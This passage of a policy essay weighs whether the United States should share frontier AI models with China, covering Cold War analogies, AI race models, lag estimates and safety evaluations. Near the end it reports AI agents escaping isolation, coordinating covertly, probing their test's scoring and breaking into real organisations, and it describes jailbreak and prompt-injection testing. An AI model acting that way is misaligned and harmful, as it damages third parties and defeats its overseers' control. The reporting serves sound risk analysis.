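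Gorbachev accepted the idea of open laboratories, but only if the two countries first banned weapons in space. He argued that a device able to destroy missiles might also strike targets on the ground, and that researchers would probably find things they had not expected. He said the Soviet Union had to consider worst cases. He also doubted that Reagan's offer was sincere, because the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

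Gorbachev told Reagan that the reason for the programme was the new military spending it would bring, which a Soviet scientist had told him would be between $600 billion and $1 trillion. Reagan called this a fantasy. Like the people in the Iran surveys, Gorbachev had interpreted the offer to fit what he already believed.

Gorbachev then asked several times, with some emotion, why Reagan would not believe him when he said that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan replied that nobody could ask Americans to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence. Yet Reagan was asking Gorbachev to trust a similar personal promise.

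They met again in Reykjavik in October 1986 and discussed eliminating whole classes of nuclear weapons within ten years. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan wanted both countries to be free to deploy defences after that, and said of the American system, "We will make it available to the Soviet side if it wants it." Gorbachev wanted to confine testing of space-based parts to laboratories for the ten years, which he said would leave room for research under SDI. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

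Reagan seems to have meant what he said, but his offer did not meet the second condition for a persuasive gesture, that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make it. He gave up nothing by making it in 1985, because there was no shield to hand over, and a president planning a first strike could have made the same promise. Reagan himself said it would take years to learn whether a defence was possible, and by then his successor would decide whether to keep the promise. Even shared research might have been of limited use to the Soviet Union, which would still have had to build and launch the system.

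Gorbachev may have sounded unconvinced for tactical reasons, since praising the offer would have weakened his case for limits on the programme. But he kept asking for a restriction on testing, which would have constrained the United States at once. In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors from each country could visit the other to count missiles and watch their destruction, so neither leader had to rely on a promise to share technology perhaps ten years later.

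Unlike Reagan, a leader in AI could hand over a working model on the day of the announcement, because the technology already exists and costs almost nothing to copy. But Gorbachev's question about allies would still apply. If Washington offered China weights that it had not given to Britain or Japan, Chinese officials would want to know why.

### How Beijing reads American proposals

According to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, Beijing sees American proposals to limit AI as a trap. A limit that both countries accepted today would hold China in second place, whatever the intent. Sullivan's account fits Schaefer's reading of Beijing's position.

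Chinese analysts may also see little difference between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest quote a study of Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The study found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind is based in London. If this view persists, an American company's offer to share a model would not look like a generous gesture from an independent business. Beijing might also blame Washington if a company withdrew an offer for commercial reasons.

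Yoder and Haynes mention an older argument by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston that China's competitive behaviour in the twentieth century came from its strategic culture. If he is right, some Chinese suspicion would remain even after a well-designed transfer. American officials are suspicious too. Yoder and Haynes also describe the first Trump administration as highly confident that China was hostile, at a time when experts disagreed about its intentions.

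Beijing might react differently to sharing than to limits. A limit would require China to stop, while a transfer would help it catch up. China could also test a shared model, which it cannot do with a promise. Xi's call in September for the two countries to draw on each other's strengths suggests he would at least consider an exchange. Trump rejected the idea within days, so nobody has seen how China would respond to a real offer.

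Chip sales give a hint of how China might respond to shared models. Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 processors that Washington lets them buy. They may dislike the price or the conditions, or expect Washington to cut off the supply. Whatever the reason, being allowed to buy American technology has not led them to rely on it. Washington would find it harder to cut off model weights than chips, but Beijing would still have good reason to keep training its own models, because it would fear hidden backdoors.

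## Whether a smaller lead makes the race safer

If a leading state reassured its rival by sharing enough AI to erase its lead, neither would be ahead. Opponents of sharing expect that both states would then cut corners on safety, because neither would have time to spare. But a state that is behind also has reason to take risks, and catching up might make it more cautious. In several researchers' mathematical models of such races, whether closing the gap makes the race safer depends on a few conditions that differ from model to model.

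### How race models work

In most of these models, two or more sides compete to develop a powerful technology first, and each chooses how much care to take. Taking care slows a side down and lowers its chance of winning, but a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself.

The models also include enmity, which measures how much a side minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a side doesn't care who wins as long as the technology is safe. At 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Without enmity, nobody would have a reason to cut corners on safety. The modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no side would gain by changing only its own.

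### The leader's lead sets its safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents the first well-known model of this kind. Each team has a level of capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins for certain, so going from full precautions to none is worth one unit of capability.

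When every team knows how capable the others are, the winner's safety follows a simple rule:

safety of the winner = lead over the second team ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.5, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. To overtake the leader, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.1, and winning that way would be worth at most 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.1 (0.5 × 0.2), so the laggard has no reason to try. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would gain by undercutting it.

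If sharing shrinks the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. If the two teams are exactly level, safety falls to 0 and disaster is certain.

Sharing might also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology and merging into joint projects among the ways to do that. But their model assigns capabilities at random, so it leaves out how sharing would affect the lead. Since safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity, sharing makes the leader more careful only if it cuts enmity by a larger proportion than it cuts the lead. Halving both leaves safety unchanged at 0.5, and eliminating the lead brings disaster at any enmity above zero.

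The second-place team might not be Chinese. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning works for each rival separately, so the leader's safety can't exceed its smallest ratio of lead to enmity with any rival. Suppose an American company leads another American company by 0.1, with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese company by 0.4, with an enmity of 0.8. Both ratios are 0.5. If the Chinese company came closer, the leader would become less careful. But if the American rival were already much closer than 0.1, the leader would be careless anyway, and sharing with China would change little.

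### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster before anyone knows which team is ahead, and compare three cases. In the example below, enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
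| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely for two reasons. The best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. And a team in a five-team race that knows nothing about its standing has only a one in five chance of winning, so it worries less about the danger of winning carelessly. The opposite holds when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

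Knowledge is dangerous because it lets teams see when taking more risk would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that can see a rival close behind also takes risks. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' has no particular reason to think that a little extra risk will win it the race.

All of this model's results depend on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. The teams also choose their safety level only once and cannot delay that choice to learn more.

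### The laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that can learn as it goes on. The full text is a draft marked preliminary, and GovAI's page for the paper gives its main findings. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. In any period it can wait, or it can build and use any version of the technology it knows how to make. The most capable version it can make is the most dangerous to use. An older version becomes safer once the state has learned more, and at the third level of knowledge the danger disappears.

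A power that is behind has only its newest AI model, which it barely understands. If it catches up, it can use the same model with much less risk. An even race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader.

In one of their examples, using a version at the limit of one's knowledge causes a disaster 11% of the time, and using a version one step below the limit does so 1% of the time. Suppose that any use of the simplest version has a 14% chance of ending the race, by victory or by disaster. For the laggard, that means a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. For a state with one more level of knowledge, it means 13% and 1%. A disaster costs each side 1. Solving the model with these values gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

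| Cost of losing the race | One state ahead | States level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

When the harm to a state from losing the race is 0.1, both states wait until the technology is safe. When it is 0.7, the laggard still waits, because its expected harm is 0.70 from waiting and 0.74 from gambling. When it is 0.9, the laggard's expected harm is 0.88 from waiting and 0.84 from gambling, so it gambles, although it is much more likely to cause a disaster than to win. In that case, letting it catch up cuts the chance of disaster from 41% to 7%.

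Closing the gap between the two states hardly changes the risk in the middle row, but can raise it considerably in other cases. In another of their examples, both states hold off on using the technology while one is ahead and start using it once they are level, so closing the gap raises the chance of disaster from about 4% to about 9%.

A laggard can also be so far behind that it gives up rather than gambles, because its technology has almost no chance of working. Stafford and colleagues find that the danger is then often at its lowest. A transfer that only partly closes the gap could therefore give a distant laggard just enough hope of winning to be reckless. Sharing an older model might have this effect where sharing a current one would not.

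Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help a laggard catch up, or help the leader pull further ahead so that the laggard gives up. They say either might make the world safer in the dangerous case, but warn against treating that as a general rule. Reducing hostility never raises the danger in their model, so they think creating institutions that build trust may be the better policy.

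The model also supports the worry that sharing safety methods could speed up deployment. In the second example, when losing lowers a state's payoff by 0.3 and the newest version carries a 25% risk of disaster, both states hold back from using it. If safety research lowers that risk to 15%, both states use their newest version at every stage, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. This matters less the more hostile the states are, because very hostile states would use the newest version anyway, and safety research would make that less dangerous.

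### How much a small lead decides

The model from Armstrong and colleagues leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add it. Two states again choose between safety and performance, but the one with the better performance only has a better chance of winning. How much better depends on the race's decisiveness, written *m*:

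chance that state 1 wins = e^(*m* × performance of state 1) ÷ [e^(*m* × performance of state 1) + e^(*m* × performance of state 2)]

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At *m* = 0, each side is equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 1. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the better performer always wins.

The effect of levelling depends heavily on *m*. The figures below come from solving the model for an enmity of 0.9, when both states know each other's capabilities. They compare a race in which one state starts half a unit ahead with one in which the two start equal.

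| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a performance edge of 0.2 wins | Chance of disaster, leader half a unit ahead | Chance of disaster, states level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| 6 | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| 20 | 98% | 54% | 89% |

When a small lead barely improves a state's chance of winning, two equal states both take full precautions, because cutting corners would gain them little. If there is a gap, the laggard takes a little risk. When a small lead wins nearly everything, two equal states both skimp on precautions, and a gap between them makes the race somewhat safer for everyone. Closing the gap is therefore harmless in the first case and dangerous in the second.

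### Two effects of showing a rival where it stands

Sharing also reveals to a rival how good the leader's technology is. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. If the states learn that they are far apart, the leader has room for caution and the laggard sees little point in rushing. But if they learn that they are close, they cut safety drastically.

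The calming effect is usually the larger one. Openness is more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive, and in the main illustration it becomes so at *m* = 6. An older finding by Armstrong and colleagues still holds: states that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness would probably have slowed that race. But learning how far the Soviet satellite programme had come sped up the United States after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given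 the American programme low priority until then, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show states speeding up, which is not quite the same as taking less care.

Transferring a frontier model would both reveal how capable the leader was and bring the rival close to that level. The states would then probably know that they were close, without the reassurance of learning that the gap was large. Sharing only information, such as test results or inspection findings, would leave the gap unchanged.

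Emery-Xu and colleagues add that both sides have a reason to take less care when the loser of the race can also cause a disaster. Each side bears all the delay from its own caution but controls only part of the danger. In their model, when neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and the winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, each state chooses 45% less safety than it would if only the winner contributed.

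### What safety costs

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how much computing power each developer can afford, so it is useful for thinking about chip sales. In the model, developers divide their computing power between performance and safety, and someone outside the race can make computing power cheaper for one of them.

If a more capable system is much harder to make safe, helping the weaker developer catch up is harmful, because the two then race to the bottom on safety. Helping the stronger one is better, because it can then win and still spend more on safety. If a more capable system is no harder to make safe, or is even easier, helping the weaker developer can be beneficial. Jensen and colleagues think the first case is probably more likely.

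They also find that an overwhelming advantage for one developer can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because the developer no longer has to worry about competitors and can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A modest advantage can instead raise the risk. This supports the American preference for a large lead, but only if Washington can get so far ahead that China cannot compete, and the leader then uses its advantage to improve safety.

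### Slowing down together

These models are mostly about how recklessly two sides will race, but Fudenberg and Koh study when the two would stop. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, slower than top speed. Nothing goes wrong while the leading firm's capability stays at or below what safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good.

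A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. If both race, their profits still grow, only less quickly than if one raced alone. In one of the paper's examples, own progress raises profits at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of top speed. Suppose also that the danger is the same however far capability is above the line. Then the outcome depends on the rate at which disasters arrive:

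- Below a rate of 0.5, which is about a 39% chance of disaster per unit of time, the firms can't sustain a slower pace. Slowing to the speed of safety research would cost them more growth than the danger is worth.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both outcomes are stable. Firms that expect restraint show restraint, and firms that expect a race run one.
- Above 1, which is about a 63% chance per unit of time, racing stops being stable. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

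A unit of time here is how long profits take to grow about 2.7-fold when both firms race, so the firms hold back only when they see a very large danger. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, and if it moved at 90% of top speed, the two limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, so firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would slow down sooner.

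When one firm is ahead, the slower-paced outcome has the other firm race until it catches up, while the leader slows or pauses. From then on, both keep pace with safety research. The leader gives up its advantage because its rival will go slowly only once the two are level. This comes closest to the argument for sharing, since a transfer would help the rival catch up sooner.

But the leader has to believe that the follower will slow down once it has caught up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that would keep racing anyway earns 0.345 by racing at once and 0.340 by waiting for the rival, so it races. And if capability is already far ahead of safety research, the leader may not wait at all.

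Secrecy makes this restraint harder, because a firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen until it deploys what it has built, and a longer delay before deployment gives it a bigger head start. In the example above, if disasters arrive at a rate of 0.9, the agreement holds as long as the delay is no more than about 0.61 units of time. At a rate of 0.6, the delay can be no more than 0.09 units. Once the danger is above the higher limit, firms hold back whatever the delay, because racing would be a mistake even if nobody could see it.

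The model concerns firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. For that, each country would need to know what models the other's companies had soon after training, so sharing only public models would not be enough.

Other work reaches similar conclusions by treating the choice as one between racing and pausing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a pause removes it. If states don't think a catastrophe much worse than defeat, near-equals race because each fears that the other will get there first, but if one is ahead, it may pause while the laggard races on, hoping to overtake it. If states think a catastrophe bad enough, both pause, whatever the gap. If their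 view of catastrophe falls between these two, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Closing the gap in that case might turn a pause by the leader alone into either a shared pause or a race.

### What people do in a race game

There is very little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe one, which moved them forward by 1.5 and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had often played unsafe might lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

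The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the top risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who disliked risk in a separate test didn't play more safely. The findings about race position come from searching the data afterwards, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Players chose the unsafe step more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate was barely significant at the usual threshold, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. Players who had just played unsafe were no more careful when they were further ahead. Imitation was a more reliable pattern, with an opponent's unsafe step raising the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%.

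If this holds beyond the game, narrowing the gap would make the laggard less reckless and the leader less careful. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger, because Fernández Domingos and Han never changed how far apart the players started. Another important difference from an AI race is that a player who gambled and failed in the game hurt nobody else.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in groups of two to five. The seven systems differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Some could recite the rules but not keep track of the score, and rewording the game changed their choices. These results are weak evidence about how governments would act, and Pham and colleagues do not offer them as a substitute for human players.

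### Which conditions fit the United States and China

| Model | Levelling helps when | Levelling harms when |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | It cuts enmity by a larger proportion than it cuts the lead | Enmity falls less than the lead, with the worst result at an exact tie |
| Stafford and colleagues | The laggard is very hostile and its technology is good enough to gamble with | The laggard would otherwise wait or give up |
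| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A small edge gives little extra chance of winning | A small edge almost decides the race |
| Jensen and colleagues | Safety costs little performance | Safety costs much performance |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The danger is large enough for restraint, and each side soon sees the other's progress | The danger looks small, or either side can hide its progress for long, so the race continues |
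| Roussel and colleagues | Both states would pause if they trusted each other | Both fear defeat more than catastrophe |

China is only months behind, so it is a capable rival and unlikely to give up. Stafford and colleagues think a gap is most dangerous with this kind of rival, provided that it sees defeat as nearly as bad as an AI disaster. China's leaders have not behaved as if they see it that way, and they have announced no desperate bid for superintelligence. A crisis over Taiwan could change that quickly. The case for narrowing the gap would then be stronger, but American officials would be least willing to consider it.

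The most important unknown is how decisive a lead of several months would be. If AI takes over most AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and then the harsher results of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu apply, in which evenly matched rivals take the least care. If progress comes in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, or if nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, as Fearon argues, evenly matched rivals have little to gain from cutting corners. People who expect the most from AI, and so most want to reassure China, should also worry most about a close race.

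According to the rule from Armstrong and colleagues, a Chinese rival that caught up would change little if competition among American companies already leaves them little room for caution. But the government might respond to losing its lead by urging every American company to go faster, which their model does not include.

Both sides also hide their best work before release. The kind of restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe would require both to show models they are still testing. Neither government has agreed to that, and until both do, a transfer would close the gap between the rivals without giving either a reason to believe the other had slowed down.

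The two states would stay level only if the transfers were regular. Without a slowdown, regular transfers would keep both states in the close race that Armstrong and colleagues consider most dangerous. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would avoid this problem if it worked, because it would take two competitors out of the race.

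## How much danger one more holder adds

A transfer would give China a stronger model, whatever the effect on the race. The added danger is the difference between what China could do with the American model and what it could do with the models it would have anyway. That difference depends first on how far behind China is.

### How many months China trails

To measure the lag, researchers usually take a new model's score on a set of tests, find when a leading developer first released a model that scored as well, and count the months in between. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones also gives a rough comparison of China with the United States.

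Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests. Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model that the Beijing company released in June.

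| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, all skills, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, all skills, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all skills, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all skills, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
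| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag comes from two kinds of test. On a set of 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as an Anthropic model from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so China seems to have narrowed the gap. But UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

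Other measures make the gap look small. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). These are differences in test scores, and their size depends heavily on how hard the test is. CAISI scored China's GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 99.5% on school competition mathematics, but at 21.4% and 57.2% on building working attacks from known software flaws.

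The estimates in months may also be too low. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for public tests. The online essay *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't tune for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from third-party services that run the open models badly, according to the essay.

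The lag may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated in late November that it could reach nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips in Asian data centres and American companies have made distillation harder. That estimate is a guess, since it rests partly on Epoch AI's figure for hacking skills, which the article treats as a general one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of its report.

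All these figures compare released models. Neither country shows the other what it is still testing, so the real gap between the two frontiers could be larger or smaller than any of these figures. A gap of four to nine months fits most of the evidence.

### Why a short lag limits the harm

UK AISI treats the lag between frontier and open-weight models as preparation time. When an American company builds a model that can find new weaknesses in software, defenders with access to it have some months to repair their systems before an open-weight model can do the same. Giving China the model on the day of its release would deprive defenders of that time to prepare against China.

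Suppose China would match each American model on its own six months later, and that a new model is dangerous in China's hands until defenders have adapted. The table shows how long defenders would be exposed.

| Months defenders need | Months exposed without sharing | Months exposed if the United States shares at release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 36 | 30 | 36 |

Sharing a model adds at most six months of exposure, the length of the rival's lag. If each of those months carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, sharing it would add at most about 0.6 percentage points to the risk. All the numbers here are illustrative.

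Sharing adds most to the dangers that defenders can fix quickly. A software flaw that takes four months to patch would be harmless by the time China found it on its own, but sharing would expose it to China for the whole four months. Defenders may need many years to protect against engineered pathogens, so China would have dangerous models for a long time whether or not the United States shared.

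This limit applies to a single model. If the United States shared two models a year and each brought a new danger of the same size, the added risk would be about 1.2 points every year. China would also begin its own research from a more advanced starting point, and might overtake the United States sooner than it would otherwise have caught up. And if AI sped up AI research as much as Hendrycks and colleagues think possible, China would gain years of progress from a single transfer.

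The limit also depends on China catching up at all. Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its electricity, data and returning scientists can't make up for it. If that is right, the lag could persist or widen, and a transfer would give China something it might not soon build itself. But the chip shortage also limits how many copies of a shared model China could run.

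That second effect protects less against a single attack, which needs very few chips, than against an army running a million agents at once, which needs a great many. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step network attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### How Chinese models respond to dangerous requests

A shared model would be less likely to cause harm if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones. The best public evidence on how careful Chinese developers are comes from tests of whether their own models refuse dangerous requests.

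CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack on real software and didn't say that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

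CAISI also tried to hijack the models by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that an AI agent would read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This looks like progress from an earlier CAISI evaluation, described in CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, in which three DeepSeek models trailed four American ones in security as well as performance.

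Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is stronger than GLM-5.2 and seems no more guarded against helping hackers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work the testers gave it. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once someone had given it access, although the simulated network had no defenders watching.

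These comparisons are less even than they look, because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers but tested the American models as the public gets them, with extra filters that the companies run around the model. Z.ai may run filters on its own service too. CAISI's comparison is the relevant one for someone who has the weights, since a download comes without outside filters, but it is weaker evidence of how much Z.ai cares about safety.

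Refusals are also weak evidence of what a government with the weights could do with a model, since it could train the refusals away. The tests show how easily ordinary users could misuse a Chinese model that a company published, but no public test measures how well a Chinese ministry or laboratory would guard weights it wanted to keep secret.

China tests its own models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, rated the risks of 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025. It rated one model "controllable", three low risk and nine medium risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI. The institute has since begun a new round for 2026 and is recruiting companies through an industry alliance. But it has published most of its results without naming the models, so an American official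 who wanted proof of a Chinese developer's care before a transfer couldn't get it from those results.

### Accidents at American laboratories

American companies publish more about their safeguards, and their models refuse more. Those same companies had the most serious known accidents of 2026.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI, one of the most experienced developers in the world, did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

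METR, which tests AI models, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They had found a place to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. Nobody had told them to attack, and a better filter on users' requests would not have helped, because no user had asked for anything harmful.

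At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed accidents of the same kind. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, and one model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Both companies were testing how dangerous a model was before selling it, as a careful developer should. A Chinese laboratory that received American weights would want to run the same tests, and could have the same accident. The American reports could help it if they came with the model, since they describe what went wrong.

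The two countries' accident rates are hard to compare. The American accidents are known because Hugging Face and the developers disclosed them. Chinese laboratories might have had fewer because their agents are weaker, or might have had some that outsiders don't know about. An American official can't treat the lack of Chinese reports as a clean record, and a Chinese official can fairly ask why the country with the known break-ins should judge who is careful enough.

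### The state, its mistakes and its leaks

The danger from a Chinese government that meant to do harm is easiest to see in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The worst kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's computer. The strongest American models built one for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 built none. In July, a transfer of the best American weights would have given China's security services an ability that no Chinese model tested had. Skilled people in those services can already build such attacks by hand, so the services would mainly have gained speed and scale.

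A better model may matter less for other military purposes. The American report that Huxiu translated says leading Chinese models can already help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but that high energy use and slow responses had kept China from deploying them widely. Better weights wouldn't remove either obstacle. Large states have also long been able to make biological weapons without AI, and have good reason not to use them. The case for fearing China's government as a holder therefore rests mostly on cyberattacks and the balance of power, and much less on the pathogens that dominate public discussion.

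The evidence on carelessness is more mixed than the evidence on any other danger. Chinese models refuse fewer requests, but American laboratories have had the worst known accidents. The risk also depends on how long a model has been in use. If the United States shared a model a year after release, its makers would already have found many of its faults and could pass on the fixes, whereas if it shared the model on the day of release, both countries would still be finding those faults.

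The worry about onward leaks is mainly about criminals and terrorists, who can download whatever Chinese companies publish. Moonshot announced that it would release the weights of Kimi K3 within 11 days of launching the model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working one-click attacks. It did so for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and anyone in the world can now do the same.

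Some defenders think openness helps more than it hurts. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, thinks this is overstated and says developers should not publish dangerous capabilities. On this view, attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

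The speed of open publication also limits the harm that a leak of shared weights could do. If a thief copied an American model from a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese companies released the weights of an equally strong model three months later, the leak would have given criminals a three-month start. They may already have many of the capabilities people fear a leak would give them. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek-R1, which anyone has been able to download since January 2025, scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, above the human average of 22.6%. But a leak would do much more harm soon after a jump like the one American models made in April, which open-weight models might take far longer to match.

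If Beijing agreed to stop publishing its strongest models, leaks would matter more, because criminals would no longer get the same abilities for free a few months later. The agreement would still be worth having, but it would have to come with better security, because the weights inside a few Chinese laboratories would become much more valuable to steal.

### What happened when states shared nuclear technology

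States have shared civilian nuclear technology, which is also dangerous, for decades. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to begin a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb. The link was strongest where the recipient faced security threats. Even aid that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the chance. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

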